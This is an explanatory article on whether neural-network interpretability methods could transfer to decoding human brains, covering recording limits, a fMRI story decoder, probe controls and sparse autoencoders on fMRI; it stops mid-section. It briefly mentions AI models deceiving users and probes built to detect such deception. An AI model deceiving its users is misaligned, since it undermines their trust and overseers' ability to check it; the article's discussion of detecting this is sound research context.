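# Could interpretability methods for neural networks transfer to decoding human brains?

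## What researchers can measure in a neural network and in a brain

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks represent and how they compute it. Brain decoding is the attempt to infer, from recordings of brain activity, what a person perceives, intends or silently says. Researchers in both fields start from a table of numbers, with one number for each unit or sensor at each moment, and try to infer a statement such as "this is about a dog". They have borrowed each other's methods for decades.

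AI companies now spend heavily on interpretability, mostly for safety reasons. If a model deceives its users, its internal activity might reveal the deception. Some commenters on AI forums worry that if the tools became really good, much of the theory and technique would carry over to human brains with moderate adjustment, and would help someone build machines that read thoughts in more depth than today's decoders can. If they are right, part of AI safety research is also research on thought surveillance, which means reading a person's mental states from neural data for someone else's purposes and without free consent. An obvious reply is that much of the toolkit came from neuroscience, so there may be less to transfer back than these commenters assume. Both positions depend on what researchers can measure, because a method will not transfer if it needs information that no brain recording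 contains, however well it works on a language model.

### What an activation is

An artificial neural network takes in a sentence or picture as numbers and performs a long series of arithmetic operations on them. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The activations of one layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per unit.

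*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a network of three units as an example. Researchers run it on many texts about cats, average the activations, and get perhaps [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and researchers can check how closely the activation vector for a new text aligns with it. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which have thousands of units. Interpretability researchers call such a direction a feature. Neuroscientists can use the same word for a pattern across neurons, or across the small cubes of tissue in a brain scan.

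A computer has to calculate every activation to run a neural network, so researchers can record the activations by saving them, without a measuring instrument. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that this is like knowing the activity of every neuron in a brain and every connection between them. He added that researchers still don't know what it all means.

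### What brain recordings pick up

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Every recording method trades off detail, speed and coverage, and the most detailed ones require surgery.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, blood vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the neurons use. Haemoglobin disturbs a magnetic field only when it isn't carrying oxygen, so the scanner detects the change. The signal is slow, peaking 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire according to *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026), or 4 to 5 seconds according to *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*. Someone talking at an ordinary pace says ten to twenty words in that time, so the responses to those words overlap.

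The unit of measurement in fMRI is the voxel, a small cube of tissue. The number of neurons in a voxel depends on its size and on the density of neurons, for which estimates vary. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives common voxel widths of 3 mm on a standard scanner and 1 to 2 mm on a stronger one, with about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex. *Of mice and men* reports a lower density, about 25,700, in the human temporal cortex, and *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* uses about 16,000. At these densities, a 3 mm voxel full of cortex would hold roughly 430,000 to 1.1 million neurons, and a 2 mm voxel 130,000 to 320,000. The popular figure of "a million or so brain cells", which appears in Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*, fits only the larger voxels.

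A brain scan can contain far more values than the activation vector of a typical language-model layer, but each value pools the activity of many neurons. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* used 112,651 voxels of cortical grey matter. Dividing the cortex's 16 billion neurons evenly among them gives roughly 140,000 neurons per voxel.

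Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, argued that fMRI's main limits come from the brain's own circuitry, so better scanners are unlikely to remove them. Recordings that combined electrodes with fMRI in monkeys showed that the blood signal follows a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output. In some cases the signal stayed strong after the neurons had stopped firing. A rise in the signal can reflect more excitation, or excitation and inhibition rising together with no change in the region's output. An entry in a neural network's activation vector doesn't have this ambiguity, because its effect on the next layer is computed by multiplying it by the network's weights. Logothetis also warned that when only a few neurons support a capacity, the slow chemical effects of attention and motivation may dominate the signal, which would make rare,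 specific features hard to detect.

He still thought that coarse measurements, with voxels somewhat under a millimetre wide sampled every couple of seconds, might suit most questions about large-scale function. He thought that studying interactions across the cortex neuron by neuron would probably make little sense even if it were feasible. Someone who only wants the gist of what a person is hearing may not need recordings from single cells.

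Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp and tracks changes within milliseconds. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect from outside the head, as *First activity and interactions in thalamus and cortex* explains, so EEG detects only huge numbers of neurons acting together. Each electrode integrates signals from about 10 square centimetres, according to *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*. If that is an area of cortex 2.5 mm thick, one EEG channel mixes signals from some 60 million neurons.

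Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. It is as fast as EEG and locates activity better, because the skull hardly distorts magnetic fields. Sources differ on how much better. *Cross-species neuroscience* rates its spatial precision equal to that of fMRI within the cortex, while Zhang and colleagues give a range from millimetres to centimetres. The difference probably reflects how much the analyst assumes, since many arrangements of currents inside the head could produce the same readings outside it.

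Intracortical recording uses electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain's surface layer, the cortex. By Logothetis's figures, such an electrode can isolate the firing of neurons right beside its tip, and can also pick up the pooled firing of cells within 0.1 to 0.3 mm and slower voltage changes from up to 3 mm away. At the neuron density given in *Of mice and men*, the pooled firing comes from roughly 100 to 3,000 neurons. Surgeons can also lay a grid of electrodes on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography, or ECoG), which records a wider area in millimetre detail.

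| Method | What it detects | Detail in space | Detail in time | Neurons behind one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | 1–3 mm | Seconds | About 16,000 to 1.1 million |
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Tens of millions |
| MEG | Magnetic field outside the head | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds | Large groups, no fixed figure |
| ECoG (surgery) | Voltage on the cortex | Millimetres | Under a millisecond | A local population |
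| Intracortical (surgery) | Firing of nearby neurons | Single cell to 0.3 mm | Under a millisecond | One to about 3,000 |
| Artificial network | Activation | One unit | Every step | One unit, exactly |

Intracortical recording comes closest to the kind of data interpretability researchers are used to, but it covers very little of the cortex. A recording of a thousand perfectly isolated neurons would capture one in every 16 million cortical neurons, all from areas where the surgeon had a medical reason to operate.

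### How the access compares

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Chris Olah, lists ways in which studying neural networks is easier than studying brains. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and one of the founders of modern interpretability research, says he knows little about real neuroscience, but his list holds up well. The differences he lists are also obstacles to using his methods on brains.

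Researchers can collect far more data from a neural network than from a brain. They can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, and rerun the network if they need more. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran language models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. A brain scanner that takes one image every two seconds would need more than six years of continuous scanning to collect as many images, and volunteers come for only an hour or two at a time. The images would also be noisy. A network produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences, each time it processes the same sentence, whereas a person who hears a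 story twice is more tired the second time and knows how it ends. Heartbeat and breathing also disturb the measurement throughout.

Researchers can also share exact copies of a neural network. Anyone can download the image classifier InceptionV1 and find that unit 447 in layer 4c detects cars, so one laboratory can build on another's findings. Researchers cannot look up the same neuron in a second human brain. Even in the first brain, the neurons change over time and the electrodes eventually come out, whereas a network's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. Brains do share some features, however. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points to visual neuroscience, where researchers find similar tuning across individuals and even species, from cells in the first visual area of the cortex to cells that respond to faces.

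The largest difference between studying networks and studying brains is probably how precisely researchers can intervene. Much of the evidence that a feature does something comes from changing it and watching the result. In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run of a network with those from another run to test what effect they have. Olah mentions an image generator whose pictures lost trees and windows when researchers switched off particular units, and a game-playing agent that they made unable to see one kind of enemy while it kept its other skills. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light in genetically modified animals. In people, surgeons stimulate patches of exposed cortex to find language areas before an operation, but this is much less precise than replacing 3,000 chosen activations with values from an earlier run.

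Researchers also have a network's weights. A full wiring diagram of a brain would show which neurons connect, but not how strongly or whether each connection excites or inhibits. Researchers can use a network's weights to compute which change to an input would most increase a unit's activation. Starting from noise, they can use these changes to build a picture that shows what the unit responds to. Neuroscientists have tried the same with real neurons, using an artificial network as a stand-in. Olah doubts that this establishes what causes a real neuron to respond, because the picture may contain things that excite the stand-in but not the real neuron.

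Probes, sparse autoencoders and measures of similarity can run on brain recordings today because they need only a table of activity. Methods that require weights, or the freedom to overwrite values, mostly cannot be used on brains.

Perfect access to artificial networks has not made them easy to understand. *The Story So Far* describes how the excitement of 2023 over sparse autoencoders faded when different teams found different sets of features in the same model, and when features with clear labels turned out to respond to loosely related or unrelated text. This is a reason to doubt that understanding of brains will follow quickly. It is less reassuring about surveillance, because a decoder only has to predict well enough to be used that way, even if nobody understands the brain.

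### What the two fields already share

The idea that information sits in patterns across many units, rather than in single ones, is older than modern AI. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues published an influential demonstration of it using fMRI. They scanned people looking at pictures of faces, cats, houses and several kinds of object. They then split each person's data in half and compared the response patterns across a region on the underside of the brain between the two halves. They could identify the category from the pattern, even after leaving out the voxels that responded to that category most strongly. Years later, interpretability researchers took up the same idea with linear probes, which are simple linear models trained to predict a property from a network's activations.

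Sparse autoencoders have an even clearer precedent in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells early in the visual system respond to small edges at particular angles. They looked for a dictionary of image patches that could rebuild any natural image using only a few patches at a time, and the patches they found resembled the edges that the cells respond to. Heap and colleagues describe this as one of the founding observations of computational neuroscience, and as superposition under a different name.

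Superposition, in interpretability, is the storing of more features than there are units, so that each unit takes part in several. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where each f is the strength of one feature, each w is that feature's direction, and the number of features d exceeds the number of units. The directions then have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up some of the others. This is tolerable if most features are absent most of the time. Take two features and a single unit, and let the unit output h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. A reader who takes positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂ is right unless both features are present together. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear on one in ten thousand. A purely linear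 reader does much worse, and cannot explain more than half the variance of both features.

Neuroscientists have a related idea, mixed selectivity, and people easily confuse the two. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to combinations of the variables in a task. Suppose a monkey must remember which of two pictures it saw and which of two rules applies. If every neuron responds to the picture alone or the rule alone, no weighted sum of their activity can single out "picture A under rule 1, or picture B under rule 2". Neurons that fire for particular combinations make this possible. Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that activity in the monkey prefrontal cortex varied along as many dimensions as the task allowed, while activity in a simulated population with the same noise, where each neuron responded to only one variable, varied along fewer.

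In that example, a few variables are spread over many neurons so that a simple readout can compute more things, whereas superposition increases storage by fitting many features into few units. Shi and colleagues point out that the assumptions also differ, since analyses of how accurately mixed neurons encode stimuli give every variable a value on every trial, while models of superposition need most features to be zero. Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Orhan and Ma (2015) found that one kind of mixing caused a larger loss than halving the neurons' responsiveness.

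A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence for superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about artificial networks, and it applies with more force to brains. If a region of cortex tracks a few variables that are always present, a sparse autoencoder will still return a dictionary of features, but the brain may not keep those features separate. When Heap and colleagues replaced a language model's trained weights with random ones, sparse autoencoders in many settings still produced features that scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability, although these features tended to be simpler and tied to single tokens. Some of the apparent meaning came from the text and not from anything the model had learned. Someone who extracts readable features from the brain of a person listening to stories would likewise need to rule out that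 the apparent meaning comes from the stories.

If brains use superposition, it would also affect comparisons between brains and models. Two networks can hold identical features along different directions, and common similarity measures may then rate them as less alike than two networks that share only some of their features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* tested this on artificial vision models. Whether it holds for brain recordings depends on two things researchers don't know: whether sparse superposition describes real neural activity, and whether anyone can train good sparse autoencoders on such data.

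### Four things "transfer" can mean

People who argue about whether interpretability transfers to brains often have different things in mind.

1. The same algorithm runs on brain recordings. Someone feeds a sparse autoencoder with voxels, for example, where it used to get activations.
2. Features from an AI model explain brain data. Researchers give a language model the story that a volunteer hears, and use its activations to predict the volunteer's brain activity. A model that makes such predictions is an encoding model.
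3. Interpretability opens up the decoder. Many brain decoders are themselves artificial networks, and researchers can probe or patch them like any other.
4. People, software and ideas move between the fields.

The forum worry is mainly about running the same algorithm on brain recordings, where the limits of measurement matter most. Explaining brain data with a model's features avoids some of those limits, because the model supplies the fine detail and the recording is only needed to choose between candidates. This approach is not new. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, recount how Murphy and colleagues converted word vectors into sparse ones in 2012. Human judges could make sense of the sparse vectors far more often, with precision on a test of interpretability rising from 46% to 92%, but the sparse vectors predicted fMRI signals only about as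 well as the dense ones.

The limits on access to a brain don't apply to a decoder, because it is software. Researchers who examine a decoder's internals learn first about the decoder, and about the brain only to the extent that the decoder has captured something true about it.

Ideas and people have recently moved from neuroscience to AI as much as the other way. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes that AI researchers adopt neuroscience's habit of studying a system at several levels, from behaviour down to single cells. In 2026 Olah gave a keynote at Cosyne, the main conference in computational neuroscience, and asked the audience to help study language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, reports that the audience received the talk coolly and applauded a hostile question. The attendee has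 noticed that scientists who want to understand intelligent systems in general have mostly left for AI research, where there is much more money, and that those who stayed tend to care about animals and brains for their own sake.

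## Decoding stories from fMRI with linear models

In May 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder in *Nature Neuroscience* that turns fMRI scans of someone listening to a story into continuous text. Earlier decoders that needed no surgery typically produced single words or short sentences, as Huth explains in UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). Many later systems copy the Texas decoder's design or compare their scores with its scores.

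The general approach came from neuroscience. Huth had trained at Berkeley with Jack Gallant, whose team used fMRI in 2008 to predict which picture out of a large set a volunteer had seen, and reconstructed film clips three years later, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*. The Texas team added a language model, which they used both to represent the stories as numbers and to propose words, with linear regression as the step between the two.

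### Two linear models that run in opposite directions

A linear probe starts from activations and predicts a property of the input. For a yes-or-no property it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per unit, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score into a probability. Take a network with two units and a probe for "this text is about driving", with weights 2 and −1 and b = −0.5. A text that produces activations of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, which is a probability of 0.75. A text that produces 0.1 and 0.7 scores −1.0, or 0.27. If there are more than two possible labels, each label gets its own row of weights.

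An encoding model starts from a description of the input and predicts activity. For one voxel, the researcher puts the story's features in a table X, with a row for each scan and a column for each feature, and the voxel's readings in a column y. Ridge regression finds the weights β that minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The solution is β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, the regression could easily fit noise, because it has hundreds of overlapping features.

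With a single feature, the ridge regression weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). Suppose x is 1 when the story is about driving and −1 when it is about cooking. Over four scans, x is 1, −1, 1, −1, and the voxel's readings y are 0.9, −0.5, 0.7, −0.9. Then Σxy is 3 and Σx² is 4. Ordinary regression would give a weight of 0.75, and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 0.6. The ridge model therefore predicts a reading of 0.6 for driving and −0.6 for cooking.

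An encoding model predicts the scan that a given topic would produce. To identify the topic of a scan, someone has to suggest topics, use the model to predict a scan for each, and see which prediction fits best.

### How the decoder works

The team first scanned three people while they listened to 16 hours of stories, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the NIH, the US health agency that helped fund the work. Huth was one of the three. The stories came from two podcasts, The Moth Radio Hour and Modern Love. *MapGuide* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the data with 27,449 training scans, one every two seconds, or a little over 15 hours in total.

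Next, the team converted the stories into features by running the words through GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, and saving its activations. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards et al., 2026) rebuilt the pipeline, taking the activations from the ninth layer and giving the model five words of context. Other researchers have since tried sparse features as predictors instead.

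The team then fitted a separate encoding model for each person. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the regression includes each feature at several delays and fits a weight for each delay. The team kept the 10,000 voxels that each person's model predicted best.

The responses to neighbouring words overlap in the blood signal, so many word sequences would fit the same scan. The decoder therefore uses beam search, which keeps a short list of the best sequences so far. The language model proposes next words for each sequence, the encoding model predicts the scan that each extended sequence would evoke, and the decoder keeps the sequences whose predicted scans best match the recorded one.

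The principle behind it is Bayes' rule:

p(words | scan) ∝ p(words) × p(scan | words)

The first factor on the right is the language model's prior, meaning how likely the words are before anyone looks at the scan. The second is how well the words explain the scan. *fMRI2GES* (2025) uses the same formula for a decoder built on GPT-2.

Suppose the reading from the voxel in the earlier example is now 0.4, which is 0.2 away from the prediction for driving and 1.0 away from the prediction for cooking. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5, this reading is about 2.6 times as likely under driving as under cooking. But if the language model initially assigned cooking three times the probability of driving, cooking is still slightly more probable. A second voxel with the same weight, the same reading and independent noise raises the likelihood ratio to 6.8, which makes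 driving more probable. Real voxels share much of their noise, so 10,000 of them provide far less information than 10,000 independent measurements would.

In the Texas decoder, the prior works largely as a filter. The encoding model scores only the words that the language model proposes, so any other word is excluded, however well it would have fitted the scan.

The team could also have predicted text features from the scans, as a probe does. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to do this and used the predicted features to guide the choice of words. On the same data, their BLEU scores (a measure of word overlap) exceeded those of random text by a margin 77% larger than the Texas decoder's, averaged over the three participants. They tested on one story of less than ten minutes, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When they replaced only the Texas decoder's linear encoding model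 with a nonlinear one, it performed worse for all three participants.

### Scores for heard, imagined and watched stories

When one participant heard a speaker say "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder returned "She has not even started to learn to drive yet." It captured the gist but got most of the words wrong and changed "I" to "she". Huth told reporters that the decoder "doesn't know who is doing what to whom", according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. This would matter in an interrogation, because the decoded text of a confession could look much like that of an accusation.

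According to UT Austin, the decoded text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. People who had not heard the original story could answer nine of 16 comprehension questions about it after reading the decoded words.

The Texas decoder looks less impressive on automatic scores. *BrainLLM* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2023) compares the decoder's scores on one ten-minute story with those of text that a language model produced without brain data. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of decoded words that also occur in the matching stretch of the original. METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word as matches. Word error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to recover the original, divided by the original's length, so lower is better.

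| Input | BLEU-1 | METEOR | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brain data | 0.191 | 0.132 | 96.4% |
| Participant 1 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 94.1% |
| Participant 2 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 93.5% |
| Participant 3 | 0.247 | 0.170 | 92.4% |

The replication by Suvakovic and colleagues averaged a BLEU-1 score of only 0.181 for one participant on three other stories. Either Suvakovic and colleagues missed something or the original test story was easier to decode.

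For imagined speech, participants silently told themselves one of five short stories they had rehearsed, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output. The Gallant Lab (2026) distinguishes identification, where a decoder picks from a known set, from reconstruction, where it has to build the answer. The Texas decoder did produce text for the imagined stories, but identifying one of five is an easier test because the text only has to loosely resemble the right story.

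Participants also watched four short silent films. *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023) reports that the decoded text was more similar to audio descriptions written for visually impaired viewers than chance would explain. Accuracy was lower than for spoken stories, but the films are important evidence because they contained no speech for the decoder to pick up. Huth took the result to mean that the decoder reads something closer to ideas than to the sounds of words.

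### How much the language model contributes

Text produced with no brain data scored 77 to 82% as high as the decoder's output on BLEU-1 and METEOR. Many of the matching words are probably ones like "I", "and" and "the", which occur in almost any story, so these scores overstate how much of the meaning a language model can guess. But they still show that fluent output with a respectable score is weak evidence of decoding.

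The prior was also unusually well suited to the task. The team had trained their language model further on more than 200 million words of Reddit comments and on 240 stories from the same two podcasts, leaving out the episodes used to train and test the decoder. Ye and colleagues' system used GPT-2 XL, which was trained on general text. Without brain data, GPT-2 XL scored 0.142 on the same story and the Texas model scored 0.191. The two models differ in other ways, but familiarity with the genre may improve the score about as much as the brain scans, which added 0.04 to 0.06.

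The decoded text does depend partly on the scans. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, report that the Texas decoder's performance fell to chance when random numbers replaced the encoding model's scores. Erasing the text decoded so far caused only a temporary loss, so the decoder was not just continuing a story it had started by luck. Ye and colleagues found that brain data helped their system more when the next words were harder for the language model to predict, but the correlation was weak (0.08 to 0.15, depending on the dataset).

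The linear design also needs a lot of data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, tried a Texas-type decoder on Chinese speakers, with about two and a half hours of training recordings each. For three of the six people whose scores they list, the decoder's text had lower BLEU scores than text produced without brain content. A neural network trained on the same recordings beat that baseline for all six.

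Newer language models may improve decoding slightly, but they can also hide a failure to use the brain data. Suvakovic and colleagues fed scans directly into the billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Given the preceding text, it picked the right next word out of 100 candidates 43% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. It still scored about 43% when the researchers set all the brain data to zero, and roughly zero without the preceding text. The model had failed to use the scans or had used them badly, and its knowledge of English hid this. In the Texas pipeline, using more voxels and letting the larger GPT-2 propose words raised the METEOR score only from 0.134 to 0.144.

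More encouragingly, Ye and colleagues found that their system's gain from real brain data over shuffled data increased with the size of the language model, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters. So better language models can speed up decoding, but only if the recordings contain enough signal. Human judges modestly preferred the output made with the right scans, choosing it 48% of the time and the output made with shuffled scans 39% of the time. They could not decide on the rest.

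### What happened when participants resisted

The Texas team's decoders produced unintelligible text when tested on people whose brain data they had not been trained on. The team partly overcame this limit in 2025. Training a decoder also required the person's cooperation. Huth said a person has to lie perfectly still in the scanner for up to 15 hours and pay good attention to the stories before the decoder really works.

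The team also asked trained participants to resist decoding. While a story played, they either named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story. Both tasks stopped the decoder from recovering the story they were hearing.

The experiment's conditions favored resistance. The participants knew when the decoder was running, knew what to do, and had to resist only while the experiment lasted. Someone under interrogation might have to name animals for hours, and someone who doesn't know that a decoder is running has no reason to resist. The decoder also works on imagined stories, so a person who silently tells a different story may only be giving it that story to decode. Tang said at the press briefing that better technology could change all of this.

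### Decodable is not the same as used

The Texas decoder beat chance on most measures even with signals from only one of three language regions, according to NIH. With signals from either the prefrontal region alone or the region where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, it could reproduce most of the word sequences it decoded from the whole brain. This suggests but does not prove that the brain uses both regions to represent what the words mean.

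Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this reasoning the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. The usual defence relies on the decoder being linear. A neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs, so if a linear classifier can decode information from a group of neurons, a neuron that receives their signals could decode it too.

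Ritchie and colleagues reply that the brain may not use the information that a classifier uses. A linear classifier will exploit any difference between two conditions, including one that the brain ignores. Their main example is the first visual area, V1, where cells respond to edges at particular angles. Classifiers can tell from fMRI which angle a person is looking at, although the voxels are too coarse to separate the columns of cells that prefer each angle. One of several explanations is that the classifier picks up responses to the outer border of the picture, in which case it identifies the angle without using the brain's code for angle.

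The region with the highest decoding accuracy may not be the one that encodes the information most strongly. One fMRI study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, although most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. In macaques, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from fMRI in areas where single cells strongly represent it. A failed decoder therefore offers limited reassurance about privacy, because a better instrument might still find the information.

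Linking decoded information to behaviour helps show whether the brain uses it, though Ritchie and colleagues don't think the link is conclusive. In one experiment, researchers could decode the category of a shape from early visual areas whether or not the participant answered correctly, but from a later area only when the answer was correct. Participants therefore more likely used the information in the later area. Still, a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere.

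Interpretability researchers have run into the same problem with probes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the two fields in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They cite work showing that language models encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much the information affects the model's behaviour.

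A probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. Then they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, so that "dog" might always have label 17. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech and its accuracy on the random labels selectivity.

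The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have memorised nearly everything despite its similar accuracy on real parts of speech. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

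*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same label, so the ideal probe would memorise each word's label. Researchers can design controls that are closer to the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run and uses probes to predict which states will help the model reach the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers examined outperform this control.

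Zeroed and shuffled scans are similar controls for brain decoders, because they show how well the decoder performs without useful information from the brain. Neither kind of control shows that the network or brain being studied uses the decoded information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as evidence that a network encodes a property, which is a weaker claim than saying the network uses it. To test whether the information is used, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected. This is routine in neural networks with activation patching, but rarely possible in a human brain.

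*What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) distinguishes treating brain activity as a reliable sign of a mental process from treating it as the mechanism that produces the process. Someone using decoding for surveillance needs only the sign, but risks being misled, because a sign can stop indicating what it usually does when circumstances change. Researchers who build probes for deception in AI models have to worry about the same risk.

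### Whether decoding a story is reading a mind

Rainey (2024), in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, thinks the Texas result is impressive but denies that it recovers mental content. On his account, the system labels brain responses with likely text. A language model works from statistical associations between words and does not take into account people's reasons for saying things. He adds that podcasts share a style, which makes the language model's task easier.

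The scores without brain data support his point about style, but style cannot explain why the output followed the story a participant heard, or why it did no better than chance with random brain scores. His distinction between recovering a meaning and labelling it is harder to test, and it may not matter much for privacy. Whether or not the machine understood the story, anyone who reads that "she" has not started learning to drive knows roughly what the participant heard.

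*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* starts from a dictionary definition of mind reading as discerning other people's thoughts without the normal means of communication. It then develops stricter conditions and a way to compare degrees of proficiency. Picking out which of five stories someone is imagining meets the dictionary definition, though the proficiency is low.

An essay in The Conversation makes the stronger objection that even a perfect decoder of narratives would capture little of mental life, because people spend little of their time thinking in continuous, well-formed stories. They perceive, remember and expect several things at once. In the Texas experiments, the researchers chose the stories and films, and participants could defeat the decoder by silently naming animals. Success with these materials is no evidence that the decoder could follow a wandering mind. Its output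 would also be hard to check, since there would be no original text to compare it with. Huth and Tang think that decoding people at rest should be off limits in any case.

An interrogator can choose the topic by playing a recording or asking a question, and then has to distinguish only a few possible responses, so they might not need to decode spontaneous thoughts.

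## Decomposing fMRI recordings with sparse autoencoders

The Texas team took the features for its regression from a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also find features in the recordings themselves, without labels, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. In *BrainExplore* (2025), Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues at MIT and the Weizmann Institute in Israel trained SAEs on fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. They also adapted the automated labelling that interpretability researchers use on language and vision models. Their work is probably the clearest case of applying an interpretability method directly to human brain recordings. Other researchers train the SAE on a language model and use its features to predict brain activity, as in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026).

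### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a vector x, here the readings from the voxels of one brain region, into a list of feature strengths z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the readings as a weighted sum of patterns:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Each d is a pattern across the voxels, and b_dec is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns together to minimise

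‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

averaged over all the recordings. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once, and λ sets how costly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as the standard objective for language models, and Wasserman and colleagues use essentially the same one.

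In an invented example, a region has three voxels with readings of 1.6, 1.8 and 0.8, and the SAE has learned a "hands" pattern, (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a "ball" pattern, (0, 0.6, 0.8). Twice the first plus the second gives exactly (1.6, 1.8, 0.8), so the error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. An SAE with one pattern per voxel would also rebuild the readings perfectly, but its feature strengths would be 1.6, 1.8 and 0.8, and the penalty would be 0.42. Training therefore favours the hands and ball patterns. The middle voxel responds to both, so its reading alone could not separate them.

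The penalty also tends to make a trained SAE slightly underestimate how strongly a feature is present. For example, lowering the strength of "hands" from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

Nothing in the objective supplies the names "hands" and "ball". Most of the BrainExplore pipeline exists to find them.

### How BrainExplore puts words to a pattern

The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at around 10,000 photographs in a 7-tesla scanner. Wasserman and colleagues used a version with about 40,000 voxels per person, divided into visual regions such as the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes.

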